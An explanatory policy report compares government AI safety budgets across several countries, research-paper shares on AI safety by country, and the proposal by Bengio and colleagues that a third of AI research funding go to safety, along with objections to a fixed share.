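The figures below for Canada, the EU and Singapore come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a guide compiled in 2024 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The Australian figure comes from Dudley-Nicholson's news report *AI on a budget*. The last column uses round exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro, $0.75 to the Singapore dollar, and $0.70 to the Canadian and Australian dollars.

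| Country | Announced budget | Per year | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £60m a year from 2026/27 | £60m | $78m |
| US | $11m for 2026 | $11m | $11m |
| EU | €46.5m for setup, no period given | €9m if spread over five years | $10m |
| Singapore | S$50m for setup in 2022, no period given | S$10m if spread over five years | $8m |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | C$10m | $7m |
| Australia | A$29.9m over four years | A$7.5m | $5m |
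| Japan, South Korea, France | Not found | – | – |

Apart from the UK's, these budgets are so close that a different guess about timing could change their order. Even where the period is known, the annual average can be misleading because funding varies from year to year. Australia's institute gets only A$3.5m in 2025/26, which leaves about A$8.8m for each of the other three years.

The EU's figure is the least comparable. The European AI Office enforces the AI Act, so part of the money pays for regulation, and all of the €46.5m came out of existing budgets. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the Office isn't really a safety institute. Singapore gave its S$50m to a Digital Trust Centre that later took on the role of safety institute, and it isn't clear how much of the money was left by then.

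Canada's institute is easy to confuse with the American one because the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) gives it the same abbreviation. The Canadian institute has promised C$1m to the UK AISI's Alignment Project, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Anyone who adds up safety spending across countries could count that money under both Canada and the UK.

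### Does the United States spend less than its peers?

In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*. It took up a point Congresswoman Haley Stevens had made in a committee session, that the American AI safety institute had the smallest budget of the institutes that had announced one, at most $10m for 2024/25.

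The comparison used the total each government had announced so far, so it compared a single American budget with five years of Canadian money. The Center for AI Policy also calculated annual figures, which required assuming that the EU's setup money would last five years. On that basis, the US was about level with the EU and ahead of Canada. The Center conceded that American funding was "middling at best" by this measure, a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

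The British figure, by contrast, was easy to underestimate. The Centre for Future Generations listed £100m with "funding secured until 2030", which could be misread as about £14m a year. Its guide also mentions a promise to maintain the 2024/25 level of funding every year, and AISI's later budgets of £60m or more are consistent with that.

For 2026, the claim is true of the UK, whose institute costs about seven times as much as CAISI, but not of Canada or Australia. The $27m requested for 2027 would put the US clearly second. The Center argued more convincingly that the US should spend more because its AI industry is much larger. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Canada's, so $11m is much less relative to the economy than Canada's $7m. CAISI gets less than half a percent of American public spending on AI research, while AISI and Safeguarded AI make up between 13% and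 24% of the British total.

### China

The evidence on China mostly covers research activity rather than funding. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a consultancy, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It also notes a lack of targeted funding figures.

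China also has no single AI safety institute whose budget one could look up. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists several other bodies that do parts of the same job. One of them, CAICT, is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It tests AI output for gender bias, violent content and threats to "public order and morality", so its budget would mix safety research with content control. In July 2026 the authorities also began building a national safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) links it to concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

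State research grants are hardly clearer. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* invites proposals on explainable AI, but the same programme also pays for new kinds of AI models and uses of AI in biology and materials science, so at most part of it belongs in a broad count of safety funding. The flagship state programme on "next-generation" AI opened a new round in June 2026. Researchers have to log in to see its topics, and NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) gives no funding amounts.

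### Why contract figures can't supply the missing totals

Stanford HAI's AI Index has figures on public AI contracts in many European countries, but they leave out grants, so they can't be used as the missing totals. The contracts come to $3.7bn for 2013 to 2024, including $1.6bn for the UK, $505m for Germany and $320m for France. The Index gives $20.4bn for the United States over the same years, more than five times the European figure, but $15.9bn of that is grants. US contracts alone come to $3.9bn, about the same as Europe's.

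Contracts mostly show what public bodies buy. In Europe, government offices and public authorities accounted for 63% of AI contract spending in 2024, and health and education bodies accounted for most of the rest. The largest American buyers after the Defense Department are the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Some of these contracts may pay for research, but the totals don't separate it from ordinary software.

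The European figures also include spending ceilings that can cover several years of purchases. The Index reports British contracts of $454m in 2024. AISI's $78m is 17% of that, which looks plausible beside the British shares calculated earlier, but only by coincidence.

### Counting papers instead of money

Counting research papers allows a comparison that includes China. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory trained a machine-learning model to pick out AI safety papers in a large database of scholarly articles. It found that about 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones from 2017 to 2021 were on safety, as reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024).

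Those figures describe the years before ChatGPT. A refresh in 2026, which the Observatory describes in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, extends the data to 2024. Dividing the safety papers in the Observatory's *AI safety* page by its count of all AI papers gives newer shares:

| Country, 2019 to 2024 | AI papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% |
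| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 1,486 | 3.4% |
| UK | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% |

The apparent American fall from 5% to 4.5% is probably an artifact of changes in how the Observatory classifies papers and assigns authors to countries. In the newer data, American safety papers grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while all American AI papers grew by 35%. Chinese safety papers grew by 365%, against 119% for all Chinese AI papers, so safety's share of China's output roughly doubled.

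In *Still a drop in the bucket*, its 2025 update, the Observatory uses what it calls a "very broad definition" of AI safety. Its earlier analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the prominent topics. The shares are therefore closer to a broad count than a narrow one. The data also leave out papers published only in Chinese, which could raise or lower China's share.

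The United States devotes a larger share of its AI papers to safety than the UK does, but a far smaller share of its public AI money. This is partly because the Observatory assigns papers to countries by where their authors work, regardless of who paid for the research. Google and Microsoft are among the biggest publishers of American safety papers, and foundations and general university grants pay for others. A narrow count of federal spending includes none of this funding.

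The cost of producing a paper also varies. A doctoral student's paper on interpretability may need little more than a stipend and some computing time, while a medical AI project can spend millions on a trial before it publishes anything. AISI spends its money largely on testing models, and tests that are reported only privately to a company don't add to the count of papers.

### The proposal for a third

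*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) proposes that state research funders and large technology firms spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on a list of research problems and on ensuring safety and ethical use. Four of its 25 authors work at Chinese universities.

The list includes interpretability, robustness and tests for dangerous abilities, but also reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled cyberattacks and influence campaigns. Comparing this target with a narrower count of spending would make governments look further from the target than they are.

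The authors begin their argument with estimates that only 1–3% of AI papers were on safety. They expect more computing power to improve what AI can do without solving the safety problems, which need research of their own. Since nobody knows how long that research will take, they think it is much worse to start too late than too early. They also worry that without better methods, a careful company will fall behind rivals willing to take more risks.

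These are reasons to spend much more, but they don't lead to one-third in particular, and the paper has no calculation favouring it over a quarter or a half. It describes a third as comparable to what funders spend on making AI more capable. If all the rest went to capability research, that research would still get twice as much as safety, so the two are comparable only if a good part of the rest goes to something else, such as applying existing AI to medicine.

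For the United States, a third of the $4.2bn estimated for 2025 is about $1.4bn. NIST's AI work cost $56m that year, and NSF's entire AI budget was $965m. Moving the money from other AI research would cut that research by about a third. If that research stayed at about $4.1bn, safety would need roughly $2.1bn to reach a third, because the new money would raise the total to $6.2bn.

The UK is much closer to spending a third on safety. Safety already gets £75m, and a third of the £319m in the basic UK calculation is £106m. If the total includes the Edinburgh supercomputer, a third is £186m.

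Some newer proposals set shares of computing power instead of money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. In 2023, OpenAI similarly pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI.

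### Objections to a fixed share

One objection is that companies should pay. They have the money. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in the United States at $286bn in 2025, about 200 times the $1.4bn. Bengio and colleagues ask companies as well as governments for a third, so the disagreement is about how much taxpayers should add. Gan mentions a possible compromise from the economist Charles Jones, who has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Companies would then pay for the research, while governments could choose the projects.

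Company spending doesn't fully replace public research, because governments still need their own testers and companies can keep their results to themselves. Semafor's Reed Albergotti observed in 2024 that large technology firms had been publishing less of their research since ChatGPT made it commercially valuable.

It is also doubtful that enough researchers exist to use the money well. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 620 people working full-time on technical AI safety, so $1.4bn a year would be more than $2m for each of them. But that count is based on dedicated safety organisations, while the Observatory, using a broader definition, finds nearly 2,000 safety papers a year with American authors. The proposal for a third also uses a broad definition, so many more people could compete for the grants. A lot of money could also be spent on computing without hiring new staff.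 Because training researchers takes time, a possible shortage is a good reason to raise funding over several years, but a weaker reason not to raise it at all.

The overlap between safety and ordinary AI research is harder to deal with. Albergotti notes that companies would say they build safety into their normal work, and that researchers may have to build advanced AI to learn how to protect people from it. He favours a large increase in grants and computing for AI research in general. Bengio and colleagues would reply that general progress is unlikely to solve safety problems by itself. Even if they are right, a legal minimum would give agencies a reason to relabel projects. The NIH's AI total has already risen largely because officials counted more existing work as AI, and agencies could move robustness research into a safety category just as easily.

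Gan uses an economic model to explore when this overlap matters. In the model, one company divides its computing between customers, safety research and building stronger models, and a regulator sets the safety share before knowing how well safety research works. In the cases Gan tested, fixing a constant share in advance did little harm as long as safety research did not also make AI more capable. When it did, the regulator's choice was harder, because safety research also brought dangerous abilities closer. The model covers a single company during very fast progress, so it is only loosely relevant to government grants.

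Others care more about what a budget achieves than about its size. In Australia, Senator David Pocock criticised the safety institute's funding as modest next to Britain's and Canada's. The minister responsible, Tim Ayres, answered that the institute would have features comparable to those of its peers and would grow stronger over time. Safeguarded AI is a better example of why spending alone is a poor measure, since ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme when commercial models overtook the plan. Timing can matter too. In Gan's main scenario, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, though these percentages follow from assumptions about risk and are not forecasts.

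Results are hard to use as a target, however. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that a model lacks one. A legislature can check whether an agency spent $50m on safety research long before anyone can tell whether the work prevented an accident. Tamlyn Hunt, whom Semafor quotes from *Scientific American*, rejects both approaches. He argues that nobody can make a superintelligent system reliably safe, so the only answer is to stop building such systems. If he is right, no share of research funding would be large enough.
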